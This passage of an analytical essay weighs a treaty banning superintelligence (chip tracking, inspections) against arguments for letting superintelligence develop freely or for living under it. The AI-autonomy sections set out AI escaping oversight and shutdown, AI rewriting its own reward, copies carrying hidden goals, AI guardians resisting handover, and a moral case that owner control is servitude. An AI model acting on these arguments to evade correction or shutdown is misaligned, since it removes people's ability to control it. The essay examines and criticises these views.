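They would also have to find the chips that people already own. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

The treaty would work roughly as follows.

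1. Within 120 days, each country finds every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, and moves it into a registered facility. The owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are.
2. Inspectors and cameras watch the facilities continuously. They measure power use and can repeat a sample of the declared work to check that the owner described it honestly. Where inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the chips stay off.
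3. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer submits its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve in writing.
4. If a country suspects a secret site elsewhere, it can ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours.
5. Countries that break the rules face sanctions. As a last resort, other members may sabotage or bomb the facilities, and the treaty asks everyone else not to retaliate.

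Aguirre would rely more on the chips. Each could carry a secret key and stop working unless it regularly received permission from a regulator. The regulator could also check roughly where each chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that responds to a regulator's station within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of it. Aguirre thinks current chips already have enough security features for a first version. Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably defeat such features at present, and that robust ones are two to five years away. Until then, the treaty would need many more inspectors than Aguirre's scheme.

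The treaty's fourth step has a weakness. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The two countries best able to build a superintelligence could therefore each block an inspection of their own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and each country would still have its satellites and spies, as well as informers, who would be offered protection and asylum under the treaty.

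### Secret projects

A determined government could probably break the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach it, and by the same arithmetic a hidden cluster of 1,000 would need about 12 days. But the limit is deliberately set far below the scale of a frontier project. Those 1,000 chips would need 32 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Even 10,000 would need more than three years, and inspectors would have that long to find them.

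So the countries enforcing the treaty only have to detect violations large enough to matter before they finish, and the gap between the limit and the dangerous level gives them time. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that governments may start to build large secret facilities as they realise what superintelligence could do, though such facilities probably did not exist at the time. A country that hides 100,000 chips before it joins could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months.

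### Cheaper algorithms

The safety margin is calculated for fixed training methods, so it shrinks as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After six years at that rate, developers would need about one seven-hundredth as much. The hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could then do in 16 days what would have taken it 32 years, and inspectors would be unlikely to find it in time. Better chips would shrink the margin further.

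Aguirre accepts that his limits on computation will become harder to maintain. He would lower them as methods improved, and if computation stopped being a useful measure, he would switch to rules based on each system's abilities and risks. He argues that even temporary limits are worth having because they give people time and put them in a better position to make the next decision.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on more efficient AI chips. They think it could work because few people have the necessary skills. The leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. Governments would interview researchers who had worked on banned subjects and keep track of their jobs, and some organisations would have on-site auditors.

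Kurzweil's warning about tyranny has more force here, because a ban that began by counting chips would end up supervising what scientists study and publish. American law already treats some privately created information about nuclear weapons as secret, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. Supervising research would also work least well where it matters most, which is when someone discovers a completely different route to machine intelligence. A few researchers with ordinary computers might then be enough, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a small project could escape notice.

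They also answer that superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom, since perhaps one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This argument is more convincing if superintelligence is close, because supervising several thousand specialists then seems a small restriction for preventing that. If it is many decades away, people would live under these controls for a long time and get little in return.

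Another part of the design quickly became outdated. The treaty mostly restricts training and lets people run existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By late 2026, AI agents at OpenAI were completing many short research tasks under human direction. Scher and colleagues had already said that once AI can do a substantial share of AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people use existing models. That would be more intrusive, which is their main reason for wanting a treaty before the danger is obvious.

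### What people would give up

A world without superintelligence might miss cures, cheap energy and discoveries nobody can yet imagine. Aguirre thinks the loss may be surprisingly small. Some of the most useful scientific systems are narrow and take little computation to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into the language model GPT-4. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if nobody trained anything larger. The world also has millions of scientists who could do more with better tools.

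Aguirre argues that waiting is safer than rushing for benefits that only superintelligence could provide. If people wait, almost everyone can still benefit later, but if they rush and fail, nobody may be left to try again. "Almost everyone" is an overstatement, because around 60 million people die each year, and a cure that arrives 30 years late comes too late for most people who are old or ill now. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably accept a shorter wait and a higher risk than someone who gives equal weight to future generations. Aguirre agrees that the delay is a real loss, but points out that cures would be of little use in a society that AI had helped to destroy.

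### How long a ban would have to last

A permanent ban will almost certainly fail unless the yearly chance of a breach keeps falling. But the people who signed the 2025 statement asked for a ban only until superintelligence is safe and the public wants it. Scher and colleagues give their treaty no end date and think it may have to last for decades, but they too describe conditions for ending it, including a track record of several years in solving the problem of making AI behave as intended.

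A simple model shows how even an imperfect ban could help. Suppose that each year researchers have a chance *s* of learning how to build superintelligence safely, and someone has a chance *f* of building it without that knowledge. If both chances are small and constant, the chance that safety comes first is about *s*/(*s* + *f*). With *s* at 5% and *f* at 20%, that chance is 20%. If a ban cuts *f* to 2%, it rises to 71%. These rates are invented, but the conclusion that an imperfect ban can still be worth having does not depend on their exact values.

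The benefit depends on how the ban affects safety research. Researchers may need to study more capable systems to learn how to control them, and the treaty would allow them few such systems, though it makes exceptions for safety evaluations. If the ban halved *s*, the chance that safety comes first would be 56%, still much higher than 20%. A ban could do harm if it slowed safety research more than it slowed the race.

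Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the safety research, in which case a brief pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because a system clever enough to solve the problem might itself be misaligned, while a weaker, safer one might not be able to solve it. They think a five-year halt could substantially reduce the risk but might be too short, and they prefer a long halt that leaders can end early.

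Borretti asks what should happen if superintelligence can never go well, a possibility he thinks people are unlikely to consider if they believe superintelligence is inevitable. In the model, *s* would then be zero, and no ban could last long enough for a solution to arrive, but a ban could still postpone the disaster. Cutting the annual chance that someone builds superintelligence from 20% to 2% would lengthen the average wait from five years to fifty.

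## The case for letting a superintelligence go its own way

A ban offers little to people who think that superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does, or that the universe would be worse without it. Some of them would rather let it develop freely. Those who favour departure want the machine to leave so that people can keep Earth, while those who favour succession think it may rightly take humanity's place and may not care whether it leaves.

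### Moravec's machines in space

Moravec, the roboticist who wrote *Mind Children* (1988), thought machines were far better suited to space than people. A small probe can cross the solar system without the air, pressure and shielding that a person needs. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, which Elon University traces to a 1992 library conference, he expected organisations of ever cleverer robots to spread through space and transform whatever they occupied.

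Moravec explained to Platt (1995), in *Superhumanism*, an interview for *Wired*, how some robots might end up on their own. Companies would set up research divisions in space, starting each with a small "seed colony" of robots that sent its results back to Earth. When a company went out of business, nobody would supervise its machines. In the passage that Elon University keeps on record, Moravec calls the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". In this story, a superintelligence becomes free because its owner ceases to exist, without anyone deciding to free it.

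Some of those who left might once have been people. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) described intelligent machines as the children of human minds and said people would want these children to surpass them. He expected many people to become "ex-humans" by uploading themselves, while the rest lived on Earth in comfortable retirement. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Blair asked about Moravec's pension plan for workers whose jobs robots had taken.

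Moravec thought the machine civilisation would eventually absorb Earth too, and he called this desirable as well as inevitable. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), a message to an online discussion, therefore describes the period when the machines leave Earth alone as a temporary stability. For Moravec, departure is a stage on the way to succession, so anyone who wants only the departure has to explain why the machines would leave and stay away.

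### Energy, materials, room and cooling

The simplest reason for a superintelligence to leave Earth is energy. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that needed much more power than Earth can supply would do better to build solar collectors in space. Asteroids hold metal, rock and ice, and their gravity is so weak that lifting material off them takes very little energy.

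The AI researcher Hugo de Garis emphasised how much room a superintelligence could take up. His 2008 paper *The Artilect War*, which shares its title with his 2005 book, uses "artilect", short for artificial intellect, to mean a machine with godlike intelligence. He thought that circuits built at the scale of atoms would explode from their own heat unless they used reversible computing, in which no step loses information and so, in principle, no step has to give off heat. Designers could then build three-dimensional circuits of any size, and an artilect could grow as big as an asteroid.

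De Garis estimated that a human brain handles about 10¹⁶ bits per second, from 10¹¹ neurons that each have 10⁴ connections signalling up to ten times a second. He put a hand-held artilect at 10⁴⁰ and an asteroid-sized one at 10⁵². These figures assume a computer that stores one bit on every atom. He expected one by about 2020, but it still did not exist in 2026. Speed is also not the same as intelligence, and de Garis acknowledged that the best supercomputers of 2008 nearly matched the brain's rate without being intelligent. His own numbers also weaken the case for leaving, because a hand-held artilect would already be 10²⁴ times as fast as a brain and would need an asteroid only if it kept wanting more.

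Cooling is a reason to move somewhere cold, but mainly for a machine that has plenty of room and can compute slowly. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to temperature, so a computer at 30 kelvin (−243 °C) could in theory erase ten times as many bits with the same energy as one at room temperature. But a machine in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it, and the heat a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. At a tenth of the temperature, a radiator of a given size sheds a ten-thousandth of the heat. Since each erasure needs only a tenth of the energy, the radiator can support a thousandth as many erasures per second.

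Distance would be a drawback for a mind that spread across the solar system. A signal from Earth takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, and an ordinary processor runs through more than 350 billion cycles in that time. The mind's parts would spend most of their time waiting for messages from each other, so it would probably turn into many separate minds.

### Staying put and turning inward

James Lovelock, who proposed that living things and their surroundings form a system, Gaia, that regulates Earth's climate, expected the machines to stay on Earth. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an extract from his book *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock (2020) uses "cyborg" for a being made entirely of engineered materials that has designed and built itself from today's AI systems. He thought cyborgs would keep the peace with people because, "initially at least", they would need the living world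 to keep the planet cool.

The danger Lovelock had in mind was a runaway climate. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, he puts the limit at an average temperature of 47 °C, compared with about 15 °C now. Beyond that, water vapour would trap more heat, which would evaporate more water, until Earth became like Venus, where electronic life could not survive either. He thought it very unlikely that Earth would get that hot in the imaginable future, unless an asteroid or a huge eruption disabled its natural cooling. The danger gives the machines a reason to protect the climate, but only while they live on Earth and have no cooling system of their own. Lovelock compared people living beside them to pets, or to the plants at Kew Gardens. He still favoured "setting free the cyborgs", because he saw a small chance that they would evolve to complete whatever purpose the universe has.

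The futurist John Smart predicts that advanced civilisations will move into "inner space" rather than spread outward. He first presented this "transcension hypothesis" to an academic audience in 2010 and restates it in *The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart, 2021). *The "Transcension Hypothesis" and the "Fermi Paradox"* (Messerly, 2016) summarises it as the claim that every sufficiently advanced civilisation will compute at ever smaller and denser scales until it arrives at something like a black hole. Signals would have less distance to travel, which would avoid the delays that come with spreading out. IEET's *The Transcension Hypothesis* explains that Smart rejects the common practice of ranking civilisations by how much energy they use, and prefers to rank them by the smallest things they can engineer, from genes and molecules down to elementary particles.

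Smart's hypothesis would explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. Lovelock argued from the same silence that nobody has built thinking machines before us, because the machines would be everywhere by now. Since the silence fits both accounts, it is weak evidence for either. Smart also predicts that signs of life should vanish from planets as their civilisations mature, and that inhabited planets should be rarer in the older, inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone. Astronomers can't test these predictions until they have found enough inhabited planets to compare.

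If Smart is right, people would lose little territory by letting a superintelligence go. Moravec also expected machines to turn inward, but after they had expanded. In his account, as the unclaimed frontier shrinks, each group of robots increasingly succeeds by making better use of the matter it already holds. Smart's idea therefore supports letting a superintelligence go only if the machines turn inward early.

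### Succession as something to welcome

De Garis called people who want to build artilects Cosmists and their opponents Terrans. In an early version of *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) explains that a Cosmist would consider failing to create the next form of intelligence a "cosmic tragedy" because it would freeze evolution at the human level. Cosmists see a human life of 80 years as tiny beside a universe of a trillion trillion stars, and building artilects gives them something close to a religion. De Garis said that his own work filled him with religious awe, but that he also feared what it might do to humanity. When he asked his audiences whether people should build artilects despite the risk of extinction, they usually split between 60–40 and 40–60.

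Richard Sutton is a more recent and more cheerful advocate. He won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain rewards. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps: humanity has no government or consensus to decide how the world should be run; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concludes that succession to AI or to "augmented humans" is inevitable, so people who merged with machines would count as successors too.

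The first step is weaker than it sounds, because only the few parties able to build superintelligence would have to agree to stop, and they could do so while disagreeing about almost everything else. The last step holds only if the gap in ability is very large, since the most intelligent people don't generally hold the most power. Even if all four steps are true, they show only that succession will happen, and Sutton himself says it could turn out well or badly.

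Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming it. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust and stars, planets, life, and now designed beings. Living things reproduce without understanding how they do it. Parents, for example, can make an intelligent child but cannot explain how the child's intelligence works. Sutton expects designers to understand the minds they make, which would let them improve those minds quickly and in many ways. He thinks people can choose whether to regard these minds as their offspring and take pride in them.

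Patel objected that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand them the future. He also pointed out that people don't fully understand the machines that may take power. This is a problem for Sutton's "age of design", since today's developers can't explain much of what goes on inside the AI systems they train. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls states or atomic bombs, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. He thinks people should concentrate on their own lives and families, and he finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one's own way.

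Sutton has taken the same position elsewhere. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that he called the creation of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good" and said that many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control. In *The future of AI* (2026), the abstract of a talk he gave in February, Sutton says people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), an interviewer asked Sutton whether humans would become irrelevant if Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, succeeded. He replied, "I don't think that's true at all," and predicted a more interesting world for them. He evidently means that people will lose their leading place but not disappear.

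Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. This condition is hard to reconcile with the idea that succession is inevitable. If large majorities in the United States and Britain oppose developing superintelligence, as polls have found, a succession that went ahead anyway would fail his condition.

Dan Faggella, who founded the AI research and publishing firm Emerj, sets stricter requirements for a successor. He uses the term "worthy successor" for a mind so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. He thinks it must be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. Because a machine could be powerful without meeting these requirements, he opposes an unrestrained race and wants international coordination first. But there is no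 accepted test for consciousness, and a machine trained on human writing could describe feelings it didn't have.

### The mind's own course and everyone else's future

The case is partly moral. Most people think it is wrong to stop an adult from running their own life just because someone else would profit. Adults have this claim because they have interests, understand their situation and can make plans, none of which obviously requires a biological body. A superintelligence might meet these conditions more fully than any person does. If so, making it work for its owners forever would be a kind of servitude. Having built it would not justify this, just as having raised a child does not entitle parents to keep that child as a servant in adulthood.

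This argument assumes that the machine has interests, which is doubtful. A system might steer itself brilliantly and feel nothing, in which case switching it off would do it no harm. Even if it does have interests, there is a case for restraining it, since John Stuart Mill's classic 1859 defence of personal freedom allows society to restrain people to prevent harm to others. De Garis's Terrans argue along these lines when they call the Cosmists supremely selfish for risking the lives of people who never agreed to the experiment as well as their own. People do impose small risks on strangers, for instance by driving, but drivers accept the same risk from everyone else, and traffic cannot kill all of humanity.

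The analogy with children also works against complete freedom. Parents let go of a child after years of raising it, and Patel suggested that developers should likewise give AI good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, without planning its whole future. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, though he accepted teaching general principles. The makers of a superintelligence will give its first version some starting aims, on purpose or by accident, so they cannot avoid influencing it. If they decline to choose those aims, they leave them to chance.

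The moral case applies only to a mind that already exists. If nobody builds a superintelligence, no mind has been denied its freedom. People who believe they would owe a superintelligence its freedom but could not safely grant it have a good reason not to build one. Supporters who argue for building one also need the Cosmists' claim that the universe would be better for containing it.

De Garis expected the dispute to end in a war that would kill billions, starting with a Terran attack while the Terrans could still win. He based that estimate on the rising death tolls from the Napoleonic Wars through the two world wars, which is very little evidence. According to Finney, de Garis also imagined the Cosmists escaping from a Terran-controlled Earth. The builders would then leave along with their machines, and the Terrans would still have to trust whatever the Cosmists built.

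### What owners would give up

To let a superintelligence develop without interference, its owners would have to give up the right to inspect what it is doing and planning, the ability to retrain it or switch it off, and ownership of the system and probably of the hardware it runs on. Their investors, who have put in vast sums, would get no further returns unless the machine chose to trade with them. Giving up one of these things would not necessarily mean giving up the others.

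Owners might agree to part of this. A company could promise not to retrain its system but continue to sell the system's discoveries, or give up the profits but keep an off switch. Neither would be a full release, since a system that must make money for its owner or avoid displeasing whoever holds the switch is still working within human limits. The power to correct the system matters most for everyone else's safety and is the hardest to recover. An owner who has stopped watching the system can resume from a distance, but may need the system's permission to regain the ability to switch it off.

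The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is an obstacle to letting a superintelligence go its own way in space. It makes a country responsible for what its companies do there and requires the country to authorise and continually supervise those activities. Launching something into space does not change who owns it. If Moravec's company went bankrupt, its government would still have a duty to supervise the robots, whether or not it could. A government that deliberately let them go would need to change the treaty, withdraw from it or break it.

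Letting a superintelligence go is a choice only while someone can still do otherwise. If Aguirre is right that a person could control a superintelligence no better than a fern could control General Motors, its owners never have that ability, and deciding to build the machine also means deciding to let it go. If control works, the choice stays open as long as control lasts. A system might also leave Earth while it is still fairly weak and improve itself later. Its owners would then make their last decision at the launch, or when they can last send a shutdown command that it will obey. They may not recognise that moment, because the machine is not yet a superintelligence.

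By default, the decision to release a superintelligence would belong to the company that owned it and the government with power over that company. Growiec predicts that a handful of unusual people will launch superintelligence without humanity's consent, and the same reasoning applies to releasing one. Sutton's preference for decentralised cooperation doesn't solve this, because if no central authority can forbid a release, a single owner can decide for everyone.

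### What a free superintelligence would become

The case for letting a superintelligence go its own way assumes that it would do something worthwhile. Menezes (2016) argues in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that it would either stop doing anything or care only about its own survival.

Menezes defines intelligence as the ability to maximise a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. In a designed system, people choose the rule. His example is a puzzle in which a program slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. The program loses a point for every move and gains 100 for finishing, so the best possible score from two moves away is 98. If the program can rewrite its own scoring rule, it can switch to one that always gives an infinite score, and then it has no reason to move a tile. He thinks that any designed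 superintelligence will eventually do the equivalent, because by definition it can defeat safeguards that people invent, and that it will be inert afterwards.

An evolved system has no such rule to rewrite. Lineages that stop trying to survive die out, and Menezes concludes that whatever remains will act to keep itself going and that people could not control it. He adds that a designed superintelligence might start an evolutionary process before it learns to rewrite its own rule. The better people protect the rule, the longer the system takes to rewrite it and the more likely evolution is to start first, so strong protection may make the system more dangerous.

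The first half of the argument has a gap. A system that wants the tiles in order can foresee that they will stay out of order after the rewrite. If it judges the plan by its present rule, it has a reason to reject it. Omohundro and Bostrom expected advanced AI to protect its goals for this reason. Menezes's conclusion follows only for a system that cares about the score itself, whatever the score stands for. Even that system might stay active, because if it wanted to keep collecting a high score for as long as possible, it would have a reason to protect its power supply. Menezes also allows that consciousness might matter in a way his account of utility functions leaves out.

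*AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), a Chinese report of Sutton's speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, describes a design in which an AI agent sets its own intermediate problems and learns from its own experience. Sutton said the design was not ready and that general machine intelligence might be five, ten or twenty years away. The agent would still learn from rewards, and if it became able to change its own reward, it would face the choice Menezes describes.

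The second half of his argument is a more serious problem for departure. Evolution needs copies that vary and survive at different rates, and a superintelligence spreading through space could easily produce them. Sutton told Patel that an AI might send out copies of itself to learn new things and then find it dangerous to take them back, because what they brought back could contain viruses or hidden goals. Copies that could not safely rejoin the original would go their own ways. Those best at gathering material and making more copies would become the most common, and Moravec's term "wildlife" would fit them well.

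If a superintelligence copied itself and its copies competed, letting it set its own course would not guarantee that it kept to that course for long. Its makers might have admired its curiosity or kindness, but its distant descendants would keep those qualities only if the qualities helped them compete. The makers could try to prevent this by designing it never to copy itself, but that would interfere with its development, and it might find a way round the restriction.

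## Living under a superintelligence without trying to match it

If a superintelligence stayed on Earth, people would live under it, whether it developed freely or its owners kept control of it. Some writers think people could knowingly accept this and live well.

### Four of Tegmark's futures

The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them. In the four below, people live alongside a superintelligence, but on very different terms.

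| Scenario | Who holds power | What people keep | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Superintelligences and other property owners | Their property and territory | The machines stop respecting property rights |
| Protector god | One almost all-knowing AI, in hiding | Daily self-government and a feeling of control | The AI's aims change |
| Gatekeeper | One AI that acts only to prevent another superintelligence | Nearly everything except further technical progress | Someone builds a rival unnoticed |
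| Zookeeper | One all-powerful AI | Survival, for some of them | The AI no longer wants to keep them |

The libertarian utopia sounds the most equal. Math Scholar's *The future of artificial intelligence* describes it as a world where strictly enforced property rights separate people from the machines. But property rights work among people because courts and police are stronger than any single owner. In this world the machines would be the strongest party, so nobody could stop them from taking people's land.

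The gatekeeper is the closest of the four to a ban. It would stop anyone from building another superintelligence, without governments having to trust each other. But somebody would first have to build one superintelligence and give it exactly the right goal.

People might be happy under a protector god, but many would doubt that it existed, so they would hardly be accepting second place knowingly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses the work of the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes domination, where AI actively exercises power over people, from disenfranchisement, where it plays the key role in deciding humanity's future. A protector god would mostly disenfranchise people, whereas an AI zookeeper would dominate them.

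### A guardian meant to step down

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a guardian that, unlike a gatekeeper, would not stay in charge for ever. He calls it mildly superhuman, but he imagines it as far above people as people are above apes, which would make it a superintelligence. It would watch the world through surveillance systems and command a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include abolishing disease, scarcity and involuntary death, and stopping any technology that threatened its work. It would be strongly inclined not to change its goals, quickly raise its own intelligence or do anything that a large majority of people would oppose. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI.

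Goertzel accepts the sceptic's premise that nobody can halt technology. Like Joy, he fears what small groups could do with it, and he doubts that human institutions can keep watch. He therefore wants a guardian while people work out how to create something better. He thinks this guardian would be much easier to build than a machine that could safely improve itself without limit.

Other researchers dispute that last claim. *Nanny AI* includes an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *LINK* (Althaus, 2011), thought it would be even harder, because the designers would also have to specify a particular task. Goertzel answers that the hardest problem is keeping a mind's goals fixed while it rewrites itself, and that his nanny would barely rewrite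 itself. This limit would help, but the designers would still have to write the right goals, and he admits that this problem has no perfect solution.

The handover is another difficulty. If a large majority wanted to keep the nanny after 200 years, its duty to step down would conflict with its reluctance to defy them. Its instruction to stop technologies that pose a threat might also lead it to block its own successor. A temporary nanny could easily become permanent, and Goertzel's later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, considers a version designed to prevent runaway machine intelligence forever.

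### Why second place might be good enough

People need very little by a superintelligence's standards. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that humanity will end up with a tiny share of the available resources but could live very well on it. It estimates that a civilisation spreading from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies, so even a billionth of them would be four galaxies.

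The essay also argues that people need not fear being treated like farm animals. Those animals suffer because people want something from them and get it more cheaply by treating them badly. A superintelligence would have no use for people, so it would not have this reason to mistreat them. But it would have no practical reason to keep them alive either, so the argument works only if the superintelligence cares about people at least a little.

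Material abundance alone doesn't make a life worthwhile. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem. People have lost their jobs, and many of their other activities have become pointless too. Nobody needs to exercise if a pill does the same for the body, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge into the brain.

Bostrom argues that a good life can still contain pleasure, rich experience and activities that people do for their own sake. People can also adopt artificial purposes. A golfer who wants to get the ball into the hole with a club gains nothing from a machine that drops it in. Other purposes come from traditions and relationships, as when a friend wants you, rather than a better singer, to sing at her wedding. None of this requires being the most capable, and millions of people still play chess even though a computer beat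 the world champion in 1997.

However, the inhabitants of Bostrom's utopia can redesign their own minds, so his book is more about living without being needed than about staying unenhanced. The case for staying unenhanced is mainly about freedom. Someone may care more about remaining the same person, or about a way of life they share with others, than about becoming cleverer. Refusing enhancement would be expensive in an economy that pays people for their abilities, but much less so if machines did the work and everyone received a share of the proceeds. Refusing would also keep the choice open, because a person could still accept enhancement later, while an enhanced person may be unable to go back or may no longer want to.

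*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats a small share of resources as a serious loss. The matter in that share could support only so much computation, so people who later wanted to become as powerful as the leading machines could not.

### The Amish

The closest human example may be the Amish, Christian communities in North America that travel by horse and buggy while living beside a society that keeps developing. Tegmark's summary mentions them in a different scenario, where the whole world gives up modern technology.

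Each Amish church district decides which technologies to allow, rather than rejecting technology in general. Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that members review their rules twice a year, before communion. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. According to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*, the bishop decides which questions come up for a vote, and leaders may allow a device temporarily or wait to see how it affects a neighbouring district.

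The Amish judge a technology mainly by its effect on the community. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s, then disconnected them together in 1910 after gossip over the lines caused quarrels. Families later shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. More recently, Nolt found districts where people had swapped their mobile phones for wireless boxes that carry calls but not text messages or video. Many Amish are allowed to hire a driver but not to own a car, because owning one would make them too independent of each other. According to *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Amish leaders told Ems they feared new technology would weaken people's sense of purpose, which is also Bostrom's worry.

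Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 421,200 Amish people in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. At least 85% of Amish children join the church as young adults. The college says the population doubles about every 20 years, but at the average growth rate since 2017 doubling would take about 22 years, and at the past year's rate about 28.

Few outsiders join the Amish, so their growth depends on large families. If a couple has five children and 85% of them stay, just over four Amish adults replace the two parents. With two children per couple, only 1.7 would replace them, and the community would shrink by 15% each generation. An unenhanced community with small families would therefore have to keep nearly all its children or attract converts.

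It would also need protection. Some early Amish in Europe were drowned for their beliefs, and Liberty's *Amish v. State* credits William Penn, who offered them a haven in America, with saving them from extinction. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to keep their children out of high school. According to Pew Research Center, Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the state had little to gain from the extra schooling, while the Amish had a lot to lose.

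In *United States v. Lee* (1982), however, the court required an Amish employer to pay Social Security taxes. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, the system could hardly function if many religious groups had exemptions. In these two cases, the Amish got an exemption when it had little effect on the wider society, but not when it threatened something the government considered essential.

People living under a superintelligence would be in a much weaker position than the Amish, who are as intelligent as their neighbours. The Amish can argue in the same courts and earn money by selling things outsiders want, and their children can leave and take up almost any career. An unenhanced person could not join the superintelligences as an equal without accepting the changes their community had refused. An Amish district can judge a telephone by watching what it does to people. People living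 under a superintelligence might not understand its inventions, and it might be better at persuading them than they were at judging it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a less comforting comparison with Indigenous peoples of North America. Many now use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and share their knowledge more widely, but they remain marginal in the countries that surround them. Settlers wanted their land and took much of it, while the Amish mostly bought farms within the settlers' system. How the weaker group fares may therefore depend largely on whether it has something the stronger group wants.

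### The pull towards enhancement

Even if living below a superintelligence were comfortable, people might still compete with each other. Suppose enhancement is risky and its only benefit is an advantage over people who don't have it. Each person may decide that the advantage is worth the risk. If they all do, nobody gets ahead and they have all taken the risk for nothing. The Amish limit this kind of competition by deciding together which technologies to accept, but people who live among strangers would find that harder.

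In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s and to increase their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Musk is more worried about what happens to people who don't merge with machines. He has warned that even a kind superintelligence would leave them in the position of house cats, and he co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to connect brains to machines. Its first patient, a paralysed man who received an implant in January 2024, could move a computer cursor by thinking, but that is still very far from keeping up with a superintelligence.

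De Garis doubts that people could remain the most intelligent beings for long by merging with machines. According to Goertzel, de Garis points out that a grain of sand could in principle compute far more than the whole human race does now. The machine part of a merged mind would soon do almost all the thinking, and the human part would become irrelevant. If he is right, people can choose whether to merge with the machine, but it will outclass them either way.

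The pressure to enhance oneself would also be weaker in some ways than it is today. A slightly cleverer lawyer can now earn more than a rival, but neither would earn much if machines did all legal work better. People would still compete for status, and parents might not want their child to be the slowest in the class. These motives could be enough to make enhancement common, though they would be less pressing than the need to earn a living.

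### Institutions that no longer need people

People who stayed below a superintelligence might still lose influence over their own societies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people to function. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and they also influence them by being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their deliberate choices carry less weight too. This could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power and each one did what its users asked.

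Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs.

About 60% of American national output goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, so firms mostly make what people want and people can mostly pay for it. In the economic part of the argument, competition would push firms to replace their workers with AI and then to let it make decisions, because waiting for human approval would slow them down. People who expected this would invest less in their own training, which would speed up their replacement. Eventually machines might outbid people for land and energy.

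*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an informal reply, objects that people can lose their wages and still have an income. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If AI systems earn wages, competition among them may push their pay down to the cost of running them, because they are so easy to copy. Governments could also tax those wages heavily.

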